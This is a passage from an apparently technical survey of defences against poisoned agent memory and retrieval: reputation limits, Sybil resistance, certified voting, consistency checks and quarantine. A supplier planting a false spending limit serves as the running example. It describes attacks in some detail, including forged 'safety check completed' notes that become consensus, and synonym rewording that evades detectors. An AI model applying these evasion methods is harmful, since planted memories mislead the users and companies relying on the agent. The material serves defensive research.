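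The theorem is consistent with Resnick and Sami because it limits how many false identities may vote on one item, though it allows any number over time. The loss grows with the logarithm of that limit. To enforce the limit, Yu and colleagues suggest requiring voters on crowded items to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week, so that ten billion votes would take about a million hijacked computers. On a year of data from the news site Digg, with ten billion false voters per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad. If Alice had used the system for a month before the attack, the figure was about 4%.

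### Pooling the experience of many users

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considered a whole community that shares its experience. In each of T rounds, a protocol decides whether two of the N users should interact, or one user and a resource such as a restaurant. Each interaction has a payoff between −ρ and ρ. Let H be any group of honest users, and let OPT(H) be what they would have earned by interacting only with one another. The protocol guarantees them an expected total of at least

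OPT(H) − O(ρ · ∛(N · T²))

where O(…) hides a constant factor. The guarantee holds for every honest group at once, without anyone knowing who belongs to it. With k = T/N rounds per user, each additional dishonest user costs the honest ones at most about ρk^(2/3) in total. At k = 1,000, that is 100ρ, constants aside. Christiano also proves that no protocol can get the cost below about ρ√k, or 32ρ here, because the honest users need that much bad experience to identify a dishonest one statistically.

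The theorem assumes that identities are verifiable, that honest users follow the protocol and that they learn their own payoff after every interaction. It also assumes that either users can compensate each other with payments, the two sides expect equal payoffs, or one side is a resource with no payoff of its own. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) strengthened the result with a protocol that works even when a large majority of users are malicious, and that reaches optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user.

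In both versions, the benefit comes from pooling. Thousands of assistants that share their experience of a supplier could quickly learn whether to rely on it, whereas one company's assistant can learn only from its own orders.

### Why counting identities fails

Each of these limits depends on how many identities an attacker controls. When one attacker runs many identities to pass as independent sources, security researchers call them Sybil identities. Email addresses cost almost nothing, so a supplier could easily run fifty.

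Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to detect false identities without a central authority. A program that interacts with others only through messages can confirm that two identities are separate only by setting them a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as fifty participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass as any number.

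Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem of false identities. If a new identity needs q accepted ones to vouch for it, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can admit as many more as they like. Requiring confirmation by two independent sources has the same weakness if two existing sources can vouch for a new one.

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves a related result, that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities, apart from trivial ones, such as a function that gives everyone the same score. A reputation function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of who trusts whom, so that renaming the participants doesn't change the scores. Suppose seven real suppliers vouch for one another in some pattern, and one of them scores highest. An attacker can create seven false suppliers with the same pattern.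 The function must then give the false leader the same score as the real one, because nothing in the pattern distinguishes them.

According to Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric function can stop an attacker from improving their rank, even if the attacker can add only one false identity. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

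Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric reputation functions resist false identities. These functions measure trust along paths from a particular starting point, so a copied network gains nothing unless someone in the original network trusts it. Traupman likewise says in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that personalised reputation is necessary for full resistance.

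### Trusted seeds, entry costs and real spending

A developer can start with a set of people they already trust. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which has scored YouTube videos on the Tournesol platform since September 2023. The system gives initial trust to users with an email address from a domain where one person can't easily open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's. Trusted users can vouch for others. A user with full trust passes on about 0.13 of that trust by vouching for one account and about 0.76 in total by vouching for a hundred, because the accounts share it.

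Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouching can change everyone's trust by a total of at most four times that user's own trust. A user with a trust of 0.1 can therefore add at most 0.4 of trust in total, even with a million false accounts. For the purchasing assistant, the seeds might be the finance manager and the existing supplier register.

Charging for entry also helps. Loiseau notes that a fee can deter whitewashing, in which someone abandons a bad reputation and returns under a new name. But honest newcomers have to pay it too. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* uses computing puzzles as the fee and reduces this burden. If the attacker does computing work at rate T and honest participants join at rate J, the defence requires work at a rate on the order of √(TJ) + J, so an attacker who does a hundred times more work increases the defence's work only about tenfold.

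*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses past payments to rate providers that a buyer doesn't know. Its data cover 66 million purchases by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, over 157 days. The method looks for customers who have paid both the unfamiliar provider and one the buyer already uses, which creates paths of payments between the buyer and the unfamiliar provider. In the simplest version, the rating is the most money that could flow along these paths, where each payment limits how much can pass through.

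Suppose a buyer has paid $100 to a translation service. An attacker creates a false customer who pays the same service $30 and then pays $1,000 to the attacker's own service. The $1,000 payment costs the attacker only the transaction fee, because they are paying themselves. But the flow is the smallest of the three payments, the $30, which the attacker doesn't get back. Creating more false customers doesn't avoid this cost, and the rating can never exceed the $100 that the buyer has spent.

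In tests on 813 buyers, manipulating the best-performing version cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, about 23 times as much as manipulating ordinary collaborative filtering, which counts shared customers. For 23.6% of buyers, that version's top-ranked provider was the next new one they bought from, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers.

The sums may still be small. The average buyer in the full data set spent about $37, and an attacker would gladly pay 20% of that, about $7.50, to win one large order. Anduin also assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers. A payment shows that somebody bought a service, but not that the provider's statements are true. A purchasing assistant could reasonably use paid invoices as evidence that a supplier is real, but they should not let the supplier change the company's spending limit.

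### Facts that nobody checks

The influence limiter, DSybil and Christiano's protocols all require feedback on outcomes. Some entries in the assistant's memory get this feedback. A delivery date proves right or wrong within weeks, and an invoice confirms a quoted price. But nothing automatically tests a note that the spending limit is $9,000. If the assistant places an $8,000 order without approval and nobody objects, the software might count the silence as confirmation and raise the reputation of whoever planted the note.

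Agreement with others is a tempting substitute for feedback. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, applies track-record weights to a knowledge base that several AI agents share. Agents vote on whether to accept an entry, and those with better records have more weight. An agent's record improves when its contributions are accepted or when its vote matches the final decision. Its reputation is

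r = a / (a + b)

where a and b both start at 1 and count good and bad outcomes, with older ones fading over time. The voting weight combines r with a global score called EigenTrust, which spreads trust outwards from a chosen set of agents, and newcomers get only a minimum weight.

In simulations with 100 agents, the protocol's precision was 0.826 under moderate adversity and 0.807 under heavier adversity, compared with 0.791 and 0.740 for a simple majority vote. Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under heavier adversity. Having agents commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's added over 8 points in both cases. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks, including Sybil identities, to later work.

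The record in this design measures agreement with the group, not accuracy. If attackers win a vote, they gain reputation and the honest agents who opposed them lose it, which makes the next vote easier for the attackers to win. Johnson also warns that agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The formula also lowers r slowly when lies follow a good record. After twenty good outcomes, ignoring the fading, r is 21/22, or 0.95. One lie lowers it only to 21/23, or 0.91, and it takes twenty lies to reach 0.5. Under the influence limiter, a single lie after the same record removed three quarters of the reputation.

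### Cheap facts and expensive ones

Even the influence limiter treats all items as equally important, so an attacker can build a reputation on minor items and then use it to lie about a major one. Suppose a supplier reports twenty delivery dates correctly and then announces a new bank account by email. If the software uses one reputation for everything, it gives the new account a 93% probability of being genuine. If the account is false, the theorem still holds, because the supplier has removed more squared error than it adds. But one $50,000 payment to the wrong account costs far more than the accurate delivery dates were worth. An attacker who takes over an honest supplier's mailbox can use the reputation that supplier has already earned.

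Measuring reputation in money would make this harder. If v is the amount at stake, the software can set β to R/v, up to a maximum of 1, and multiply each gain or loss by v. The same proof then limits damage weighted by the money at stake. A correct report about a $20 cable, starting from a 50% forecast, earns at most $5 of reputation, so an attacker would need about 1,600 such reports to gain full influence over an $8,000 order. But an honest supplier of cables would need just as many, and the software has to know the stakes before it uses a claim.

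Slow feedback gives an attacker another opening. The limiter's proof assumes that the software updates R after one report before it relies on the next. If the supplier in the numerical example lies about ten open orders at once, each lie carries the supplier's full reputation of 0.867. The total damage is about 6.2, roughly eight times as much as when the lies come one after another. The software can prevent this by setting reputation aside for each claim until the result is in, but a note may stay in use for months, which would leave an honest source with little influence in the meantime.

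Keeping a separate track record for each kind of claim would stop a supplier from using accurate delivery dates to gain trust for its claims about bank accounts. But on subjects where claims can rarely be checked against outcomes, such as the company's spending limit, every source would stay near its starting reputation and the software would accept almost no claims. The finance manager's statements about the limit carry authority because the manager sets it, and the assistant can recognise that authority only from a correct origin label.

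## Answering from random subsets and taking a vote

When neither an origin label nor a track record shows which notes to believe, an agent can answer the same question several times from different small subsets of its memory and take a vote. If few notes are poisoned, most small subsets contain none of them, so most answers are clean. Like the median, a vote limits the effect of a few bad entries without identifying them, but it works on whole answers instead of single numbers. It can also come with a certificate, a proven upper limit on attack success that holds for every attack within a stated limit, including untried ones.

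### One entry, one vote

The idea comes from work on poisoned training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) wanted to protect an image classifier from someone who adds images to its training set. They assign each image to one of many partitions, using a number that a hash function computes from the image. They then train a separate classifier on each partition and let the classifiers vote on new images. Because an image's partition depends only on the image itself, adding or removing one image changes only one partition, and so at most one vote.

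Suppose the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. At worst, a corrupted classifier switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Apart from a small correction for ties, the result can't change as long as the number of added or removed images is at most

(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

If 15 classifiers vote 11 to 4, the gap is 7, and no three inserted images can change the result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are harder to classify, they certified at least half against only nine.

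Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, pointed out that nearest-neighbour classifiers already take such a vote, because they give a new example the majority label among the most similar training examples. Each poisoned example therefore corrupts one vote. In Levine and Feizi's scheme, altering an existing image can corrupt two votes, because the image may move from one partition to another. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, a nearest-neighbour method had a certified accuracy 40.8% higher than Levine and Feizi's scheme.

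Similarity search also returns nearest neighbours, so the same certificate applies when each retrieved note gives one clear answer and ordinary code counts the answers. If 11 of 15 notes name one person as the approver for laptop orders and four name another, three planted notes can't change the result, even if each replaces a true one.

Rose and Oprea (2026) write in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that voting has become the most popular way to prove that a model is robust to poisoned training data. They present a framework for deriving certificates for schemes that combine random subsets with random noise. But most of this work concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas an agent usually answers in sentences.

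### Voting on sentences

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved passages. Its system, RobustRAG, divides the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group, and combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer.

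For multiple-choice questions, code can simply count the answers. Free text is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" give the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to combine such answers:

- Keywords: the software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that occur often enough. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. One planted passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one.
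- Word-by-word prediction: the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) separately from each group, and the software adds up the probabilities. Since each probability lies between 0 and 1, one group can change the sums only so much. For long answers, if the two leading tokens are too close, the software uses the token that the model would choose without any passages.

To certify a question, the software works out every final answer that a given number of planted passages could produce and takes the worst one. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and could certify 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and could certify none. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Xiang and colleagues mostly considered one planted passage in ten, and they note that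 the useful sound passages must outnumber the planted ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone.

Certifying each token separately isn't enough. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that a token's certificate assumes all earlier tokens stay the same. If an attacker can change an early token, the guarantees for later tokens no longer hold. RobustRAG avoids this problem by following every continuation an attacker could cause.

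### Dropping documents that contradict the rest

Keywords lose much of what a longer answer contains. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep whole documents instead and remove those that disagree with the others:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
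4. The model answers the question again from that set.

The gain was largest for long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten documents, a judge model gave ReliabilityRAG 80 points out of 100 and RobustRAG 61. When the top-ranked document contained a malicious instruction, the scores fell to 78 and 60.

Shen and colleagues prove that if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the chance of keeping a planted one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof requires an accurate contradiction detector. With m sound documents, the chance that the detector wrongly sees a contradiction between two sound answers must be below μ/m, where μ is less than ½. This limit tightens from below 6.25% for eight sound documents to below 1.25% for forty. Their detector is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These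 figures make it doubtful that the detector would qualify for large sets, though they don't directly measure the error rate in the theorem.

For larger sets, Shen and colleagues take 20 random samples of two documents from the top 50 and apply the same method to the resulting answers. Each document's chance of selection is 10% lower than that of the one ranked above it, so the top document appears in about 19% of the samples and the last in about 0.1%. Favoring top-ranked documents makes sense for web search, because search engines have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings, but a memory store that ranks by similarity has no such protection.

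*PRA-RAG* (2026) embeds combinations of passages and looks for a centre close to most of the resulting embeddings. In one test, it limited attack success to 1% with 62% accuracy. It might do worse against a false spending limit, since notes that differ only in a number have almost the same embedding.

### How SMSR works

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, applies random subsets to agent memory. The name stands for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval. Its first component discards entries without a valid signature, which stops an attacker who can write to the database but lacks the key. The second deals with poisoned entries that carry valid signatures, for example because the agent wrote them itself:

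1. The software retrieves a candidate pool of the m entries most similar to the question.
2. It draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. It repeats this n times, each time drawing from the full pool.
3. A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The software finds the most common label and returns the first answer that has it.

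All entries in the pool have the same chance of selection, so a poisoned entry gains nothing from ranking first within it.

Suppose t of the m entries in the pool are poisoned. The probability that a subset contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of 20, subsets of five and one poisoned entry, p is simply the chance that this entry is among the 15 left out, which is 15/20 = 75%.

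For the worst case, Sharma assumes that every subset with a poisoned entry produces the malicious answer. The attacker then needs at least three such subsets out of five. The probability of exactly i is C(5, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75⁵⁻ⁱ, so the bound is

0.0879 + 0.0146 + 0.0010 = 0.1035

or 10.4%. The bound rises quickly with more poisoned entries. The table includes the tests that Sharma ran, each with 450 trials.

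| Pool | Poisoned entries | Clean subsets | Bound on attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 75.0% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 55.3% | 40.2% | not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 39.9% | 68.4% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 54.5% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 31.8% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 19.6% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

More runs help only while most subsets are clean. With one poisoned entry in a pool of 20, seven runs lower the bound to 7.1% and eleven lower it to 3.4%. With three poisoned entries, about 60% of subsets contain at least one, so more runs raise the bound.

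### What the tests measured

Sharma invented a company and 15 questions about its rules, such as expense limits and how long to keep personal data. The store held 10 or 20 genuine notes, and the poisoned notes looked like ordinary policy updates. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both agent and judge. Without a defence, poisoned notes with valid signatures succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, attacks on the larger store again succeeded 8.0% of the time.

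Sharma also tested a more realistic attack, in which an ordinary user gets the agent to write the poisoned note. It succeeded in 65.3% of trials without a defence and 5.3% with SMSR, again with 20 genuine notes in the store.

Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma ran 80 of these trials across four settings, or 20 per setting, so the drop is one question. The trials used the smaller store, where each subset contains half of the ten notes. Sharma doesn't report accuracy for the larger store, where each subset contains a quarter of the notes. Accuracy there could be considerably lower, because random subsets are as likely to leave out true notes as false ones.

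If the finance manager stated the $5,000 limit only once, that note appears in 25% of subsets from a pool of 20. It has a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five subsets, the same chance that limits the attacker. Otherwise, most runs would lack the note, and the assistant would probably say that it doesn't know the limit. With five true notes in the pool, at least three runs would include one of them about 95% of the time. The measured 85% suggests that the test questions didn't each depend on a single note.

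The software could ignore runs in which the model says it doesn't know, as RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG do. But then a single run with the poisoned note could decide the answer alone, and the chance that at least one of the five subsets contains that note is 76%. The 10.4% bound holds only because runs without an answer count against the attacker. None of these votes helps much with a fact that the store records only once, since the agent either gives no answer or lets a single false note compete equally with the true one.

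### How many entries an attacker can add

The certificate is useful only with a limit on the number of poisoned entries in the pool. To keep the bound at or below 10%, Sharma's formula requires a pool of 21 for one poisoned entry, 39 for two and 57 for three, or about 19 per poisoned entry. For five poisoned entries in a pool of 95, the formula gives 9.5%, which contradicts Sharma's claim that with five or more the bound stays near 100% however large the pool is. But in a pool of 95, each true note would appear in only about 5% of the subsets, and the pool would have to include many notes that have little to do with the question.

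Sharma suggests limiting the number of planted entries with quotas on how much each user can write, a filter for near-duplicates, and logs that let someone remove planted entries later. But an attacker can get around the quotas by using many accounts, and around the filter by rewording notes. Yang and colleagues also found that poisoned content can spread to later entries, so one successful attack may put several poisoned entries in the pool.

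### A plurality is not a majority

The proof assumes that the attacker needs a majority, at least three of the five runs, but the algorithm returns the most common of three labels, which can win with fewer. If two answers are malicious, two are correct and one is neither, the top two labels tie, and the algorithm doesn't specify how to break it. If ties go to the attacker, two runs can be enough, and the worst-case bound for one poisoned entry in a pool of 20 rises from 10.4% to 36.7%.

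With seven runs, the attacker can win without a tie, since three malicious answers are enough if the other four split into two correct ones and two that are neither. This raises the bound from 7.1% to 24.4%. Such splits probably didn't matter much in the tests, where the measured rate stayed at 8.0%. A developer can make the algorithm match the proof by returning an answer only when at least three of five runs agree on it, though the agent would then decline to answer somewhat more often.

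### A judge that knows the answer

Sharma specified the correct answer and the attacker's answer for each test question, and the judge's labels depend on them. A deployed agent doesn't know which answer is correct or which is the attacker's. If it knew that $9,000 was the attacker's figure, it could reject it without a vote.

The judge would instead have to group answers by meaning, without knowing which group is right. The bound could still hold, because the attacker's answer would still need at least three of the five runs. But the software must process each answer separately, so that text in one can't affect how it groups the others. This is easy for a spending limit, since code can extract the dollar amount from each answer and count how often each amount appears. The code should then return only the agreed amount, because a full answer containing it may still come from a subset with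 a poisoned note and could include another false claim.

A language model would probably have to group longer answers, and it would be reading text that the attacker influenced. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker might get a harmful answer past the judge. In the tests, two judge models agreed on 97.6% of 84 answers, but both had reference answers, and the tests didn't measure how either would perform without them.

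Comparing answers by their exact wording avoids the need for a judge but helps the attacker. Suppose two of five runs read the poisoned note and both answer "The limit is $9,000". The other three find no limit in their notes and each say so differently. The malicious answer wins with two votes to one for each of the others, even though most runs were clean. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. It happens because a false claim tends to be specific and easy to repeat, while "I don't know" can be phrased in many ways.

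In one test with 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 93.3% when the software compared exact wording and on 13.3% when the judge labelled the same answers. The 13.3% was partly luck, because the attack succeeded in 37.8% of 450 trials using the labelled vote. Sharma didn't repeat the exact-wording vote on that scale, so it remains uncertain how much labelling helps.

### Agreement between memories

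A vote can also check the memories themselves before the agent uses them. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model work out separately what each retrieved memory implies for the request. The software drops a memory if the reasoning based on it differs too much from the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson, and the agent has to revise any later plan that resembles it.

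Wei and colleagues tested this defence, A-MemGuard, against Chen and colleagues' attack on a medical-records agent. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time. With A-MemGuard, the attack achieved its final effect in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and retriever. The reduction of over 95% reported in the abstract matches the results for retrieval, an earlier stage of the attack. The success rate of another attack, made through ordinary queries, fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini. The effect on ordinary work varied, and the largest drop in accuracy was from 83.0% to 71.3%.

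The check depends on having enough sound memories to compare. When Wei and colleagues retrieved eight memories instead of two, final attack success fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 47% to 66%. A single memory has nothing to be compared with, so the adapted version of A-MemGuard in the *MemForm* benchmark (2026) skips the check in that case.

Sharma compared SMSR with a simplified version of A-MemGuard in the larger store. The simplified A-MemGuard allowed 3.8% of attacks, against 8.0% for SMSR, but it has no certificate. It compares an answer based on memory with one the model gives without memory, rather than comparing memories with each other, and uses the second answer if they differ. An invented company's rules aren't in the model's training data, so the check flagged the false ones. For the same reason it would probably flag the true ones too, but this test wouldn't show that,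 because a purchasing assistant that discarded every company rule would also do well.

### When the false entries are the majority

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents FARMA, an attack designed to defeat checks that look for agreement. The attacker plants a few notes in which the agent appears to record that it has already completed a safety check, then adds more notes that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The forged notes become the consensus, and a genuine memory that disagrees looks like the outlier. The paper assumes that the attacker can write to the store repeatedly and mark the entries as the agent's own.

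Against an agent that imports medical records, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, and adding A-MemGuard made no difference. FARMA was less effective when the agent could also see other evidence. A-MemGuard reduced FARMA's success rate from 52% to 46% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% for a shopping agent, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

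Random subsets would not help either. FARMA's standard version starts with three forged notes and adds ten more. If all thirteen reached a pool of 20, only about one in 740 random subsets of five would contain no forged notes.

Karamchandani and colleagues' proposed defence, SENTINEL, filters notes before the agent stores them. Its most important filter looks for signs of forgery, such as a note that cites more earlier runs than the store contains. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% for the medical and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes. However, its list of suspicious phrases came from FARMA's templates, and the filter gave no significant protection when an attacker who knew the patterns reworded the notes. Rewording should be less effective against Rahman and Kim's log of completed safety steps.

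## Quarantine, release and removal

A vote limits how much a suspicious entry can affect one answer, but leaves the entry in place for the next question. A memory system can also quarantine the entry, which means keeping it but limiting or blocking its effect until a stated condition is met. Quarantine suits entries that look suspicious but may be true, because someone can still reverse a wrong decision.

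### Four states

An entry can be in one of four states, two of which are forms of quarantine: hidden, and readable but barred from driving actions.

| State | Who decides | On what evidence | What releases the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | A screen that runs before storage | The text and its channel | Nothing; the source has to send the claim again |
| Stored but hidden | A screen, or a person who revokes the entry | A suspicious pattern, or news that the entry is wrong or outdated | A reviewer or a trusted record confirms it |
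| Readable but barred from driving actions | Code that reads the origin label | An untrusted channel | Independent trusted sources or the user confirm the value |
| Fully active | Code, or a person with authority over the subject | A trusted channel, or a completed release | No release needed; revocation or deletion ends this state |

For example, a note from a supplier's email might give the spending limit as $9,000. If the software refuses the note, nobody can later see that the supplier made the claim. If it hides the note, an administrator can find it but the purchasing assistant can't. If it restricts the note, the assistant can report what the supplier said but can't rely on it to place an order. If it makes the note fully active, the note counts as much as a note from the finance manager.

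The third state loses the least information, and both TMA-NM and *SAFE-Mem* put outside content there from the start. However, the model still reads the entry, which can distort its answers, as Louck found. Hiding the entry also protects answers, but if the entry is true, the assistant can't use it.

### What a write-time screen can detect

The screen in Aegis, the memory system that Karunanidhi tested, has four stages. The first checks length and format, the second looks for passwords, card numbers and other sensitive data, and the third applies fixed rules to detect typical injected instructions. The fourth uses a language model to check only some entries, such as those from untrusted channels. Aegis flags an entry if it fails any stage.

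With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the fourth stage, the screen caught 83.2% of 250 indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It also flagged 3.5% of the sentences in NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing words that often trigger injection detectors. The 1.5% false-alarm rate in the abstract is for the first three stages alone, which caught only 62% of the indirect injections. The search for sensitive data caught all of these, and the injection rules caught none. Haiku alone, used as a judge, caught 93.2% with the same 3.5% false-alarm rate as the full screen, so the other stages add speed more than accuracy.

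The same screen rejected none of the 360 false memories in Karunanidhi's poisoning test. One listed the user as having 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. Nothing in the text reveals the error, as with a false spending limit, so a better detector of suspicious text wouldn't help.

Wording greatly affects detection, even when the attacker wants a particular action. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested PromptArmor, with a small GPT-5.4 model, on malicious emails. PromptArmor detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or described false facts.

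### Why most flagged entries may be harmless

Let π be the share of new entries that are poisoned, r the share of poisoned entries that the screen catches, and f the share of harmless entries that it flags. The harmless share of everything in quarantine is then

(1 − π)f / ((1 − π)f + πr)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 new entries are poisoned. At Karunanidhi's rates, the screen would catch 83 of them and also flag about 347 of the 9,900 harmless entries, so about 81% of the quarantined entries would be harmless. A reviewer would have to read about 430 entries to find the 83 poisoned ones, while rejecting every flagged entry would discard about 347 harmless ones.

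This example uses the false-alarm rate for text with trigger words, which might suit notes about passwords and access rights. The screen flagged at most 0.1% of ordinary text, and at that rate the harmless share of the quarantine falls to about 11%. The share rises to 55% if only one new entry in a thousand is poisoned. If the attacker uses only plain false statements, r is close to zero and almost everything in quarantine is harmless, whatever the false-alarm rate.

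### Resemblance to past questions

Other detectors look for signs of an attack without judging whether the text is malicious. A planted note usually has to resemble a question to reach the retrieved set, and Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, treats this resemblance as a warning sign. Before storing an entry c, the software compares it with a list of past queries and computes

s(c) = ½ · (highest cosine similarity to any query) + ½ · (mean cosine similarity to all queries)

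It rejects the entry if s(c) exceeds μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known harmless entries. Gowda used 50 such entries for calibration.

Gowda proves that if the score uses only the highest similarity, a small continuous change to an entry's vector can't lower the score without also lowering the entry's similarity to the closest query. An attacker limited to such changes would have to give up retrieval rank to avoid detection. But attackers change words, which moves the vector in jumps, and many embedding models give synonyms nearly the same vector. Replacing about four or five words per entry evaded detection in 80% to 100% of cases without reducing retrieval.

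Even without synonym substitution, the detector caught only 40% of the entries from MINJA and 20% of those from *InjecMEM*. It caught none from the trigger attack *AgentPoison*, though it caught all of them after calibration with queries that contained the trigger, which a defender would rarely know in advance. An extended version that also compares character sequences caught 60% of the *InjecMEM* entries, or 40% after synonym substitution.

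The detector flagged none of the harmless entries, but those were synthetic reminders, preferences and similar notes. It could wrongly flag true notes that answer common questions. If employees often ask about the spending limit, the manager's note resembles their questions about as closely as the planted one does, so a threshold that flags one will probably flag both. If nobody has asked about the limit yet, the detector may miss a planted note.

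### Entries that arrive together

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) checks entries' metadata rather than their text. The check runs at retrieval and looks for coordinated poison, meaning at least two planted entries in the retrieved set. It computes three numbers: the share of entry pairs written close together in time, one minus the ratio of distinct writers to entries, and the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session.

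In the paper's example, the software retrieves four entries: three notes that one writer stored within four seconds in one session, and an older encyclopedia entry by another writer. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time, which gives 3/6 = 0.5. The four entries come from two writers, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and three of the four share a session, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. A logistic formula combines these values into a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the software flags the set.

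If the score is below the threshold, a language model estimates the probability that each entry is malicious, and the software compares the highest estimate with a cutoff. It sets the cutoff by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of N clean sets. If a new clean set comes from the same source as the calibration sets, so that all N + 1 could equally well have come in any order, the chance of a false alarm is at most

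α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082. In their workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das report results within that bound, but the slides give an average false-positive rate of 0.096, and the rate exceeded 0.10 in 23 of 48 test settings. This is probably because the bound covers only the language model's verdict. The metadata check has its own threshold, which about 5% of clean sets exceed, so the two stages together could flag up to about 13% of clean sets.

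The system detected 99% of attacks, as did the metadata check alone, while the language model alone detected 38%. But the attacks shared writers, times and tags, which the check looks for. Detection fell to 73% when the attacker rotated writers and to 47% when the attacker disguised all three signals. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude the case of a single planted note, which shows no such pattern. Honest notes can also share writers, times and tags. If the finance manager dictates three purchasing rules in one sitting and retrieval returns them with one older note, the three numbers are the same as in the attack example.

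### Save policies and retrieval screens

AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, checks both the source and the content of an entry before storage and again at retrieval. In tests with five memory systems and four models, undefended agents stored about 98% of the planted emails and calendar invitations, and the stored text altered later behaviour at an average rate of about 60%.

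The system has three save policies. The loosest asks a language model whether an entry seems useful. The middle one has the model score the entry from 0 to 1 for origin o, reliability r, type t and usefulness u. Code then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o)

and stores the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1, so one from an untrusted email with o = 0.2 has V = 0.8 and stays out.

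A plain fact, however, has t = 0, so V is zero regardless of who sent it. If the model rates the supplier's $9,000 claim as essential, U is at least 0.6 and the software stores the claim. A false bank account could also pass, because contact information has t = 0.1 and V can't exceed 0.1. The middle policy can therefore block many instructions, but it doesn't check the source of the kind of false statement that text screens already miss.

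The strictest policy scores each entry on seven items, including its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. It refuses an entry outright if the model thinks it could cause harm by changing the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. With three of the four models, this policy admitted 15% of the planted entries on average, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77%. The policy depends heavily on the model's judgement, since any memory worth keeping could change the agent's behaviour.

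The retrieval screen drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contain directives, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It is meant to treat memories as data, not commands, but it hides the whole entry instead of letting the agent read it without obeying it. With the strictest policy and the screen together, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama. Answer quality on one memory system, A-Mem, fell by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the attackers knew about the defence.

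### What should release an entry

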